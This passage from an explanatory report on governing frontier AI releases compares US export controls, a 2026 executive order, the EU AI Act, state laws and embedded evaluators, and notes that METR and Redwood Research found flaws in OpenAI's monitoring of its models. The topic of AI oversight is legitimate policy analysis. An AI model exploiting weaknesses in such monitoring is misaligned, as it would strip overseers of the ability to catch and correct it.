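The Fable 5 order raised doubts about the law as well as the evidence. The Commerce Department had never before used this power from the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, according to an expert cited by Dawn. Export rules generally cover things that leave the country, while users of Fable 5 send requests to a model that stays on its host's computers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Free-speech law might also protect the models. The settlement left these questions open. The 2018 act exempts most such decisions from the usual rules on court review of government agencies, so a company challenging one would probably have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

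An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. A developer that disagrees with the government's findings can in principle launch anyway. But S&P Global reports that Kessler told Congress companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the framework. Later in June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and limited it to vetted partners at the government's request. One person familiar with the Fable 5 case told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". Unusually for a licensing regime, it has no published standard for granting a licence.

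The European Union has more clearly defined powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch a model, so the Commission is likely to act mainly after release.

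Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market. They may skip this if the model is similar to one that is already safe enough, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The evaluators can't veto a release, but signatories also send the Commission a report on the model, with any available reports from outside evaluators, so officials may learn of a disagreement that the public system card leaves out.

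American states have mostly chosen disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act relies instead on published safety frameworks and prompt reports of serious incidents. Two California bills from 2025 concern the evaluators. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies that would certify models. Certified developers would have received some protection from lawsuits, which these bodies could have withheld by refusing certification.

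The newest instrument is also the weakest. On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a White House document promising to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR notes that these steps are voluntary.

| Instrument | Can it delay a release? | Who judges a dispute? | Appeal |
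|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes, within hours | Commerce Department | Very limited court review |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Only if the developer agrees | Nobody formally | None needed, because the developer can refuse |
| EU AI Act | No prior approval, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | European Commission | EU courts |
| EU Code of Practice | Only through the developer's own commitments | The developer first, then the Commission under the AI Act | EU courts, if the Commission acts |
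| New York's RAISE Act | No | Courts, if the attorney general sues | Higher courts |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, as proposed in 2025 | No | Certifying bodies under SB 813, for certification only | No appeal over a release, because neither bill could block one |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No | Nobody | None |

The American power that acts fastest is therefore subject to the fewest procedural requirements. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies rather than open rules for everyone. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to use a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Such a process would also help foreign governments. The Fable 5 order cut off users in Europe overnight,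 and Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch".

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work within the developer for weeks or months, with much the same access as its employees. This could remove several of the causes of disagreement described so far, because they can watch a model develop instead of receiving a checkpoint days before launch, read internal results that a system card only summarises, and examine systems that remote testers don't see. In three weeks of such work, METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring.

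In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR describes it as the field's first embedded partnership. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies, so it benefits when Anthropic's products sell, and a critical report could hurt those sales. The two companies' press releases did not mention this conflict of interest, which is less openness than AEF-1 expects of a small nonprofit.

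Accounting has dealt with the same problem. After Enron collapsed, a 2002 US law barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting services to the public companies they audit. An equivalent rule for AI would require Accenture to choose between evaluating Anthropic and promoting Anthropic's tools. The rule would also make evaluators harder to find, because few firms have both the technical skill and the staff for the role, and some of them already do business with AI companies.

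Independence matters even when evaluators have excellent access. In the earlier example, a system that passed the test with 60% sensitivity still had a 4.5% chance of a dangerous problem. Suppose an embedded team has 90% sensitivity and the same false alarm rate. If the team publishes everything it finds, the chance of a dangerous problem after a clean report is only 1.2%. That chance rises to 4.4% if the team withholds about a third of its findings, so the public gains almost nothing from the deeper access.

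Contract terms will therefore matter as much as how long an embedded team stays. The team needs the right to publish findings that the company disputes, and some protection against losing the work for doing so. It should also not be the only outside check. The Frontier Model Forum separates assessments that check a developer's existing evidence from those that test the model by different methods. Embedded staff are well placed to check the existing evidence. An evaluator with its own tests and no other business with the company is better suited to testing the model by different methods, and can contradict the embedded team as well as the developer.
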